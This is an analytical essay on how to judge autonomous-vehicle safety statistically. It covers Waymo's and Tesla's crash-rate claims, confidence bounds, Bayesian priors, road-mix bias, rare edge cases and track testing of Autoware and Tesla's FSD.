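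In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away. This account, from Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), comes partly from Waymo. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 miles an hour. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the police held nobody at fault.

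The 271.3 million miles don't include the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city they don't cover, but they do include at least two other fatal crashes. Two crashes correspond to 0.74 per 100 million miles, but the upper bound is 6.3/271.3 million, or about 2.3 per 100 million. With these data, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars are much less likely than human drivers to be involved in a fatal crash or about twice as likely.

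This comparison is rough because the national rate counts deaths, while Waymo's rates count vehicles involved in crashes. In San Francisco the speeding car hit six vehicles and one person died, so a benchmark based on vehicles would count that death seven times, once for each vehicle involved. Counting this way would raise the human benchmark above 1.02, which would help Waymo. The benchmark would also have to exclude freeways and country roads, which could raise or lower it.

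If counting crashes in which the Waymo did little or nothing wrong seems unfair, the claim could be limited to deaths that the system caused. Going by these accounts, Waymo's count might then be zero. The human benchmark would have to leave out blameless drivers too. If the drivers of half the vehicles in fatal crashes were blameless, the benchmark would be half as high, and the fleet would have to drive twice as far without a death to beat it.

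Waymo says it will evaluate deaths once it calculates that it has driven far enough to detect a difference. This is good practice because a company that checked its figures every quarter and announced a result whenever they looked favourable would have many chances to get a good result by luck, so it would wrongly declare success more than 5% of the time. The wait depends on how safe the cars are. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the national one would have an 87% chance of proving itself safer in about 620 million miles.

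### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla's service began in Austin, where Waymo's human benchmark is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Over 380,000 miles, an ordinary human driver would average

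0.38 × 3.25 ≈ 1.2 injury crashes.

A fleet that drove only as well as people would have no injury crashes with probability e^−1.235, or about 29%. For a fleet with twice the human injury-crash rate, the probability would be about 8%. The upper bound is 3/0.38, or 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about 2.4 times the benchmark. The record is slightly encouraging, but it cannot show that the cars are as safe as people.

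This calculation assumes that "notable" covers every crash with an injury, but no published definition confirms this. If the word meant only crashes with serious injury or worse, the Austin benchmark would be 0.17 per million miles, and a human-level driver would have no such crash 94% of the time, so the claim would be almost no evidence of safety. Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that government documents listed at least 17 Tesla robotaxi incidents by May. It isn't clear how many of them, if any, happened while the cars were unsupervised.

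The benchmark may not fit Tesla's driving either. It is weighted towards the parts of Austin where Waymo's cars drive most, and Tesla's cars may go elsewhere. By July Tesla was also operating in other cities in Texas and Florida, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), so some of the 380,000 miles may not come from Austin. The chance of a clean record would be 48% with Waymo's Phoenix benchmark of 1.95, and 8% with its San Francisco benchmark of 6.71.

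Waymo also adjusts its injury benchmarks for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the Austin benchmark would be about 2.2 injury crashes per million miles, and a human-level driver would have no injury crashes in 380,000 miles 43% of the time. None of these choices makes 380,000 miles enough, but together they change the strength of the evidence more than another 100,000 miles would.

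A fleet can drive enough miles fairly quickly. Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles on 3 September. If none of those miles had included an injury crash, the result would have been statistically significant against the Austin benchmark, because a human-level driver would do that well only 4% of the time. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Human drivers would average about 32 injury crashes over that distance, so it is easily enough to tell whether a fleet is much safer than people. But Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving, and a total can't be used to calculate a crash rate without a matching count of crashes.

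### Why equality is harder to prove than a large advantage

A developer whose cars are much safer than human drivers needs far less driving to show how safe they are than a developer whose cars are only as good as human drivers.

The second part of the exam example on Waymo's page illustrates this. In another class of 20, only one student fails, compared with about six expected at the district's rate. Although both classes are equally small, this result is significantly different from the district's rate and the first class's ten failures are not, because one failure is further from what chance would produce.

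Suppose that a system is exactly as safe as people and that the equivalence margin, *m*, is 20%. The data then have to distinguish a rate of 1.0 times the benchmark from a rate of 1.2 times. This is easiest to calculate with the logarithm of the rate, whose random error after *x* events is about 1/√*x*. For 95% confidence and 80% power, the number of events needed is

*x* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / ln(1 + *m*))².

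With *m* = 0.2, the formula gives about 186 events. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the system would need roughly 49 million miles. For deaths, it would need about 17 billion miles at RAND's rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 18 billion at the current rate. The formula is approximate, and RAND's version would give about 155 events, but the distances would be of the same order of magnitude.

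A smaller margin requires many more miles. Halving it to 10% raises the number of events needed to about 680. Serious-injury crashes in Phoenix happen only 0.10 times per million miles, so the Phoenix claim needs 6.8 billion miles.

Suppose a system has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the reduction Waymo reports. Over 1.7 million miles, human drivers would average 6.3 injury crashes and the system 1.1. The system would have two or fewer 89% of the time, which would be enough to show that it is safer. It therefore needs less than a twentieth of the miles that a system only as safe as human drivers would need to show that it matches them.

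This is a problem for the argument that regulators should allow self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. By RAND's formula, a fleet that was 10% less deadly than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show it. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so such cars would cover that distance in about a week if they did all the driving. But before they are widespread, regulators couldn't use deaths to tell them apart from cars that were 10% more deadly. A regulator that wants to permit small improvements therefore needs evidence other than deaths.

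The formulas so far treat the human rate as exactly known. Kalra and Paddock warned that it is uncertain, and that allowing for this would increase the distances required. Waymo used its figures for crashes in which an airbag inflated to test how much the size of the human sample matters, and found almost no change once the human data covered more than 100 million miles. The human records for a large city cover billions. More human data reduces chance variation, but it would not correct a bias, such as people reporting more or fewer injury crashes than the 32% adjustment assumes.

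### Using commoner crashes

A common reply to RAND is that safety can be judged from crashes that are more frequent than fatal ones. Injury crashes are hundreds of times as frequent, and crashes that only damage vehicles are more frequent still. RAND's own results support this, since a fleet without a reported crash would need only 1.6 million miles to show that it beats the human crash rate. RAND's Kalra and Paddock thought the miles needed to compare injuries and crashes would be impractical for a hundred cars unless the system was at least 25% better than people. Waymo has thousands of cars and a much larger advantage. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, people would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove, and its cars had about 180. With counts this large, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

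This is a good reply for injuries but a weaker one for deaths, because fewer minor crashes need not mean proportionally fewer deaths. Suppose that 90% of human drivers' crashes are at low speed and cause 10% of deaths, while the rest are at high speed and cause 90% of deaths. A system that prevents nine out of ten low-speed crashes but no high-speed ones would have 81% fewer crashes but only 9% fewer deaths.

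Reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall reduction therefore depends on how common each type is, and the reduction in deaths also depends on how deadly each type is. This could well favour Waymo, since collisions at intersections are often more violent than rear-end crashes. Waymo also argues that its cars are designed to avoid major causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk or distracted driving. Neither argument applies to crashes caused by a drunk or speeding driver in another car.

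A developer can check whether the advantage lasts as crashes become more severe. Waymo's has so far, with a larger reduction for crashes causing serious injury or worse (95%) than for those causing any injury (82%). But its figures imply only about three crashes in the more severe category, where human drivers would have had about 58. Since that category includes deaths, two of the three should be the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Among human drivers, perhaps one in twenty crashes in this category is fatal, if we compare the national death rate with Waymo's benchmark.

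Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's severe crashes are unusually deadly, and other drivers played the main part in both fatal ones. But they do show why multiplying the human death rate by 5% would be a mistake. That calculation assumes that severe crashes are as likely to kill someone when the system is driving as when a person is, which can't be established without the missing miles.

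### Starting from earlier evidence

A Bayesian calculation includes what a developer learned before the cars went on the road, which RAND's formulas leave out. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible crash rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results of the driving. It also gives the probability that the system is safe enough, which is what most people want to know. Confidence in RAND's sense only describes how often an unsafe system would pass the test.

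In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much failure-free testing can show about systems such as aircraft controls, which must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Suppose an assessor knows nothing in advance and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* miles without a failure, the chance of driving another *m* miles without one is then *n*/(*n* + *m*). A fleet that has driven 380,000 miles without an injury crash therefore has an even chance of driving the next 380,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who ends up very confident after a practical amount of testing must have been quite confident at the start.

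A developer may have good reasons to be confident at the start, including track tests, simulation and the design of the system, but it is hard to express these as a prior without implicitly assuming the answer. Two priors that look equally reasonable can lead to very different conclusions. Xingyu Zhao and co-authors, including Strigini, address this problem with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". The method then uses the prior least favourable to the system among all those that fit this statement.

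If there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is no higher than some very good value ε, and let *h* be the human rate. The worst case places all of θ exactly at ε, and all the remaining doubt just above *h*, where the system is unsafe but hardest to expose. The distance needed to become 95% sure that the system is safer than people is then

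*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (*h* − ε).

With *h* at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a tenth of that, the result depends strongly on θ:

| Initial confidence that the system is ten times as safe as people | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 560 million |
| 50% | 321 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 90% | 81 million |
| 95% | none |

A confident assessor needs less than a third of the 294 million miles in the classical calculation. An assessor who starts with even odds needs slightly more than 294 million, because the method uses the worst case for whatever the prior does not specify. In the last row, the driving adds nothing because the assessor was already convinced.

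A single death can also undo the saving. The assessor who began at 90% would then need at least 332 million miles instead of 81 million, because a death is ten times as likely per mile from a system with the human rate as from one with a tenth of that rate. The exact figure depends on the lowest death rate the assessor thinks a car could achieve, because a nearly perfect car would be very unlikely to have had a fatal crash.

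An outsider can accept this mathematics and still reject the prior. Being 90% sure that a car kills a tenth as often as human drivers do is a stronger claim than the one the driving is supposed to prove. Most of the evidence for it comes from the developer, which chose the tests, built the simulator and profits from a favourable result. Waymo's engineers may sincerely be 90% sure, while a Phoenix resident who has read about the school buses and the closed lanes may reasonably be 50% sure. After another 81 million miles without a death, the engineers would be 95% sure and the resident about 68% sure.

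A developer that uses a Bayesian argument should therefore publish the result for several priors, including a sceptical one, and explain what evidence justifies each. Regulators could also choose the prior before the driving begins, as they could with the equivalence margin. If 81 million miles are enough only for people who already trusted the system, the developer needs more miles, or earlier evidence that others can check, to persuade everyone else.

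## Checking what the test sample leaves out

These calculations are valid only if the test miles resemble the miles the claim covers. If they don't, more test miles of the same kind will make the estimated crash rate more precise without making it more accurate.

Suppose that people and a self-driving system both crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2.0 times on other streets, so neither drives better. People do 40% of their driving on motorways, while the system does 90%. Overall, the system then crashes 0.65 times per million miles and people crash 1.40 times, so the system appears to crash 54% less often.

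| | Motorway rate | Street rate | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.40 |
| System that drives as well as people | 0.5 | 2.0 | 90% | 0.65 |
| System that crashes 50% more often on every road | 0.75 | 3.0 | 90% | 0.98 |

After 10 million miles, the equally good system would have had six or seven crashes, and its developer might still hesitate to publish the figure. After a billion miles it would have had about 650, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.70 crashes per million miles. The developer could then be almost certain that the system was safer than people, when it is only as safe. The system in the last row is worse than people on every road and still appears 30% safer. A system's overall rate would reach the human rate only if it were more than twice as dangerous as people on both kinds of road.

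The remedy is to compare each kind of road separately, or to recalculate the system's overall crash rate using the mix of roads that people drive on. Both methods make the comparison less precise. Only one million of the system's 10 million miles are on streets, where it would have about two crashes, too few to judge much about how it drives there. Weather, time of day and traffic can distort a comparison in the same way as the mix of roads.

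### Autopilot and the freeway

Tesla's older driver assistance system, Autopilot, is a real example. Tesla's quarterly reports for July 2018 to March 2021 put crashes per mile 43% lower on average with Autopilot on than with a person driving and only safety features such as automatic emergency braking active. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted this comparison for differences in the roads driven.

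He took the mix of roads from a study that recorded 25 Teslas, many of them around Boston. The drivers drove 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, but only 30% of their manual miles. He took the difference in risk from the same video study he had used for sober and attentive drivers, where people crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. After the correction, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10%. In two of the eleven quarters, Autopilot had the higher crash rate.

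The correction is rough because it treats every road with a speed limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway and assumes that Tesla drivers face the same two-to-one difference in risk. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off on the freeway to change lanes or prepare to exit, when crashes are more likely. The correction doesn't account for this, so the remaining 10% could partly reflect easier driving too.

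Fewer than 1% of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. Goodall estimated that adjusting for age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters mainly when comparing Teslas with cars in general. It matters less when comparing Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas, because Tesla owners did both.

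In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports and merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that the merged category's crash rate was close to the old rate for driving without active safety features. This is odd because automatic emergency braking in these cars turns on by default at the start of every drive, so nearly all manual miles should have had it. For the first quarter of 2021, the original figures implied 51% fewer crashes with Autopilot than in manual driving with safety features, while the revised figures implied 79% fewer than in all manual driving. Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and crashes below its threshold. Goodall thought missing data or an unexplained classification method might account for the change, but he couldn't tell which from the published figures.

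### Tesla's current claims for supervised driving

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also drives on city streets, but the driver must still watch the road. In November 2025 Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles with FSD on, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). That is one per 5.1 million miles, compared with a "U.S. average" of one per 699,000. Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions, and its executives have said ten times fewer. With 715 collisions, chance has little effect on the result, so the result's value depends on whether the comparison is fair.

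Tesla says it calculates the U.S. average by dividing the miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. For its own cars, it mostly counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. A car can need towing even if no airbag deploys, so the U.S. average includes milder crashes. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared only airbag crashes for both groups, the "10 times safer" figure fell to about three times, according to Electrek. His comparison still didn't account for vehicle age, which averages 4.1 years for the Teslas and 12.8 years for the American fleet.

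Tesla publishes separate figures for highways and other roads, which should help with the road-mix problem. But the federal data have no matching breakdown, so Tesla estimates the American highway crash rate by applying the pattern among its own manually driven cars to the national total. The estimate is not based on a separate measurement of how often other Americans crash on highways.

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids many of these problems. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, uses figures of about 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD on, 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 1.5 million for Tesla's estimate of the American average on highways. Teslas with FSD on go 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas, which already go 3.3 times as far as the average.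 Koopman thinks a fair comparison could find FSD either safer or more dangerous than manual driving. Carrier Management (2026) reports that ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters asked to review Tesla's method considered the statistics misleading marketing.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a more careful case made to European regulators, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on each class of road in North America. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, against 46% of manual miles. If crashes are about three times as frequent off highways, as Tesla's November figures imply, this difference alone would make FSD look about 17% safer. This distortion is much smaller than Autopilot's, and comparing within each class of road removes it. FSD still had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collectors and 40% fewer on local access roads.

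Tesla acknowledges that this analysis does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that it does not show that FSD caused the difference. For these factors to explain the whole 40% difference on local roads, the manual miles would have to be about 1.7 times as dangerous as the FSD miles, which is quite possible since drivers decide when to switch the system on. On arterial roads the manual miles would have to be about 3.2 times as dangerous, which is harder to believe.

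How Tesla assigns crashes could add to the difference. It counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over after FSD makes a bad manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash, which lowers FSD's rate and raises the rate for manual driving. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received the data because the damage was so severe. Data could be lost this way with FSD on or off, so the loss probably distorts the comparison with the American average more than the comparison between Teslas.

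Tesla's evidence moderately supports the claim that a person supervising FSD crashes less often than a person driving a Tesla alone. It doesn't show how safely the software would drive without supervision.

On 16 June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had independently evaluated the statistics in Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They gave the agency until 6 July to reply. They also want NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, road types and operating conditions. Outsiders now depend on whatever breakdown Tesla chooses to publish, and Tesla withholds details of individual crashes.

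The mix of roads can also make a system look worse than it is. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year while miles per collision fell. With crashes three times as frequent off highways, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software drove as before. The shift may not explain all of the decline in miles per collision, and separate crash rates for each kind of road would show how much is left unexplained.

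### Why rare surprises are hard to find by driving

Even a sample with the right mix of roads can miss most of the situations in which a system would fail. Suppose one system has ten kinds of situation it handles dangerously until engineers fix them, and each kind occurs once per million miles. Another system has 10,000 such kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Both systems meet ten of these situations per million miles, so they seem equally dangerous on the road.

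The chance of meeting a particular kind at least once in *n* miles is 1 − e^(−*rn*), where *r* is its rate per mile. After a million miles, the two systems compare as follows:

| | Ten common kinds | 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | about 10 | about 10 |
| Kinds found | about 6 (63%) | about 10 (0.1%) |
| Surprises per million miles once engineers fix every kind found | 3.7 | 9.99 |

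After 10 million miles, engineers would almost certainly have found all ten common kinds, but only 1% of the rare ones.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, made this argument with larger numbers. He compared 100 kinds of surprise that each occur once per 100 million miles with 100,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would meet each of the 100 kinds about ten times, but only 1% of the 100,000. Fixing that 1% would increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare events heavy-tailed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post, warns that driving a car and fixing the failures that occur may therefore never make it safe enough, and that the car must also be able to detect when it is facing something new.

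There can be very many rare kinds of situation because ordinary things combine. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed pole, the car should stop, let them cross and then go. But if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The software may have processed thousands of signs, poles and people without learning this difference. A hundred ordinary street features can form 161,700 combinations of three, though most of them will not matter to a driver.

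Nobody knows in advance which of the two systems they have. One of Koopman's 2018 slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". But a developer's own records can give it some idea. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the share of observations belonging to kinds seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. After a million miles, roughly four of the first system's ten surprises would be of kinds seen only once, compared with nearly all of the second system's. An outsider could ask a developer for this count. However, it is hard to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, for example whether a row of cones at night is the same kind of surprise as a row of cones by day.

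A heavy tail of rare situations does not by itself bias a crash rate. If the test miles are representative, rare situations occur in them as often as in driving overall, and the total includes any crashes they cause, even if no situation occurs twice. Waymo responds similarly to doubts about difficult situations. Its cars have driven the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes, and it argues that their crash rates could not be so low if they mishandled many of the situations people face. This argument is convincing for injury crashes, which are common enough to count, but less so for deaths or for a rare event that affects every car in a city at once.

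### The power cut and the school buses

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. It later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm what to do. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed.

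The software had encountered single dark traffic lights before, but earlier driving had provided little evidence about hundreds of cars meeting dark lights at once. A larger fleet would not have provided much more. A thousand cars drive about a thousand times as far in a week as one car, but together they experience only one week of the city's power cuts, storms and street festivals. For events like these, the number of cities and seasons covered is a better measure of experience than miles driven. Koopman argues that companies should plan for a surge in requests for remote help during a power cut, and for hurricanes and earthquakes even if they have not been through one.

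Stopped school buses appear mainly on weekdays during the school year, so a fleet could drive millions of miles in July and hardly meet one. The software release that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault came out around the start of the American school year, so even a long summer record with identical software would have contained little evidence of how it behaved at a school bus.

The school bus failures also weaken the assumption that engineers can fix whatever they find. Koopman cites a March 2026 *WIRED* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network learns to drive from examples. With this method, engineers may struggle to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior. If some repairs fail, the calculations above are too optimistic even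 for the system with only ten kinds of surprise.

### Moving to a new city, road or season

Insurers have to decide how much a driving record in one place reveals about another, because they must set a price before the cars arrive. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard actuarial method to this problem. The method gives each city's own record a weight between 0 and 1, called its credibility, and takes the rest of the estimate from the other cities. In a simplified version of the model, the weight for a city with *N* crashes is

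*Z* = *N*τ² / (*N*τ² + 1),

where τ measures how much crash rates differ between cities. A city's own record counts for more when it contains more crashes, or when cities differ so much that the others are a poor guide.

Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found that each city's own record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. If a city's record showed two crashes per million miles and the group's average were four, a weight of 0.12 would give an estimate of about 3.7, and a weight of 0.46 about 2.9 (the model averages logarithms of the rates). More than half the weight in each city's estimate therefore went to the group's average, even though Waymo already operated there.

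A new city has no record, so its estimate depends on which existing cities it resembles. Jang trained a small neural network to estimate this resemblance from features such as road layout, junctions, land use and population density. The training treated two places as similar if human drivers crashed at similar rates there. That is a sensible start for pricing, but it assumes that places equally hard for people are equally hard for software. The network might miss unusual lane closures or school-bus routes that would cause a fleet trouble.

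The data are also limited. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to show that the learned measure of similarity improves the predictions. With a standard, fairly broad prior, the predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower one. This choice may be reasonable, but some of the apparent certainty about a new city comes from the prior rather than the driving data.

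Snow is harder to account for because Waymo's record contains almost none, so adjusting the human benchmark for location cannot help. Jang offers estimates for Boston and Denver, but the model's weather variable counts hours of rain or fog, not snow. Koopman points out that even conditions between two familiar ones can cause trouble. For example, a system trained on dry and wet roads may wrongly treat a damp road as one or the other.

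Human crash data do exist for freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, used records from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets. Waymo intends to report its own results separately for the two once it has driven enough freeway miles. If it instead added those miles to its present total and still compared that total with the human rate for surface streets, it would repeat the mistake in the motorway example.

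Using a self-driving system in a new country combines several of these changes. After Dutch regulators approved FSD, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. These figures came from American data and were calculated as if a Tesla using FSD replaced every vehicle, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

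### When new software makes old miles out of date

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) wrote that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". Taken literally, this would leave a company that updates its cars every few weeks with almost no usable driving record. Most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged, so discarding all the earlier miles would waste good evidence. Jang's model takes a middle course by treating each release as a possible change in risk and allowing a release to do better in one city than another.

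Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions in one total. It says that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that studies of earlier safety technology even combined data from different manufacturers. More than a third of its miles up to June 2026 were driven in the first half of that year, so the total reflects fairly recent software, though not necessarily the version now on the road.

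The argument about statistical power was stronger when the fleet was small. At its 2026 pace, Waymo drives 30 million miles in about two months. If it used one release for that distance, its cars would have about 20 injury crashes at Waymo's reported rate, compared with an average of 113 for human drivers. The upper bound on the release's injury crash rate would be about 1.0 per million miles, roughly a quarter of the human rate, so Waymo could show that a single release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

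Finding out whether one release is worse than the last is harder. If an update raised the injury-crash rate by half, the cars would average 30 such crashes in 30 million miles instead of 20. Even if Waymo knew the old rate exactly, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the change only about 60% of the time, and only after the cars had driven those miles. A fault that causes few injuries, such as passing stopped school buses, might not show up in the injury-crash rate at all. Publishing results for each release would still be useful, because in a pooled total the good record of older software could hide a large deterioration for months.

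### Samples chosen to flatter

Gaps in a sample can come from a developer's choices as well as from where and when the cars happened to drive. In 2024 *Business Insider* reported, based on interviews with current and former employees, that Tesla had prioritized data from routes driven by Elon Musk and well-known YouTubers when it trained its software.

A company might have ordinary reasons to work hardest on the streets where prominent users drive, since those users complain loudly and their videos show engineers what went wrong. But many outsiders judge FSD from those videos. If Tesla did this for YouTubers, their videos would show FSD performing better than it does for most owners, even if nobody edited them or hid a failure. Watching more videos by the same people would not reveal the problem.

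Results from fixed test routes may not hold on other roads. For European approval, Tesla reported more than 230,000 tests at particular road features, such as roundabouts and crossings, in six cities, with no safety-critical events. It broke these results down by weather and time of day, which it could not do with its fleet data. However, the cars drove set routes, and passing the same roundabout many times is weaker evidence about roundabouts in general than passing many different ones. If engineers also adjusted the software after seeing how it did on those routes, the results would be better there than on roads it had never driven.

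Tesla also reported that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 test miles in eight European countries with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That excludes any collision Tesla attributed to something else, and a supervising driver could have prevented others. Even if there were no major collisions of any kind, the distance is short. Drivers who had major collisions at Tesla's own estimate of the average American rate would have none over 793,000 miles about 32% of the time.

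To keep the developer from choosing routes that make the car look safer, someone else could pick them at random once the software is final. The developer can also publish data on all the miles its fleet has already driven, broken down by road type, place, hour, weather and software release, so that others can see which conditions are missing.

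## Testing chosen situations on a track or in a benchmark

Testers can stage many of the situations that a sample of road driving leaves out. They can have a car cut in at a chosen distance, or send a dummy child into the road, as often as they like. The University of Michigan's Behavioral Competency Test uses staged situations to test 14 driving abilities, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across oncoming traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues describe the method and its results in a two-part paper. Outsiders can run the test because it doesn't require access to the car's software.

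### Building a cut-in test

In a cut-in, another car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the tested car. Liu and colleagues describe each cut-in by the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. From then on, the other car keeps a constant speed, whatever the tested car does. This makes the test easier to run on a track, but a human driving the other car might speed up or move back if they saw a collision coming.

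Researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins, in which one vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of another, from a large collection of recorded driving to find out which distances and speeds occur in real traffic. They then graded possible cut-ins by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard drivers braked in the recordings.

| Difficulty | Braking needed (m/s²) | Recorded drivers who braked harder than the lower figure | Included in the test |
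|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 to 0.27 | – | No |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 80% | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 10% | Yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 | – | No |

A car can't brake much harder than 7.06 m/s² even on a dry road, so no driver could pass the infeasible cases. Liu and colleagues draw 36 cases from the three middle levels, with more of them at the difficult end. They run each case three times because the software may not respond the same way every time. A collision in any run means that the system lacks the ability being tested, and a system that lacks any of the 14 abilities fails the whole test.

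Liu and colleagues chose the number of cases to reach 95% confidence, but unlike the confidence in a crash-rate calculation, theirs depends on assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The assumption covers a wide range around easy cases and a narrow range around hard ones. In the cut-in example, they assumed there was no chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case. This is reasonable for brakes, since a car that can stop in 20 metres can also stop in 21. It is less reasonable for software, which might classify the other car differently at 21 metres and do something else.

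### How Autoware and a Tesla performed

Liu and colleagues first tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in a simulation of the university's test track. The operating conditions were city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and fair weather. Across 783 cases, Autoware showed six of the 14 abilities. It never crashed when responding to a car that cut in, following another car, meeting a car that drifted over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle or obeying a traffic light. It crashed at least once in each of the other eight situations.

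| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses where there is no crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car turns left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Another car enters the roundabout it is in | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right into traffic | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 72 | 3% |
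| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

An examiner who had tested Autoware only at crosswalks might have concluded that it could handle pedestrians in general, which would be a fair inference about a person taking a driving test.

The cases are deliberately difficult, so the percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The same team estimates a crash rate with a separate simulation, the Driving Intelligence Test. The testers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so it didn't have to find them with its sensors. Its six passes are therefore no evidence that it can detect a pedestrian, and its failures count more heavily against it because it crashed even with perfect information.

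On the real track, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla has since replaced. A dummy car turned left across its path, and a dummy child stepped out where there was no crosswalk, both on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla, travelling at 20 mph, passed all five cases in each situation. Autoware had failed in both situations, but in different cases and in simulation, so the results aren't directly comparable. Ten cases are very few, but they measure the software without a driver's help, which Tesla's billions of supervised miles don't.

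### What 36 passes can show

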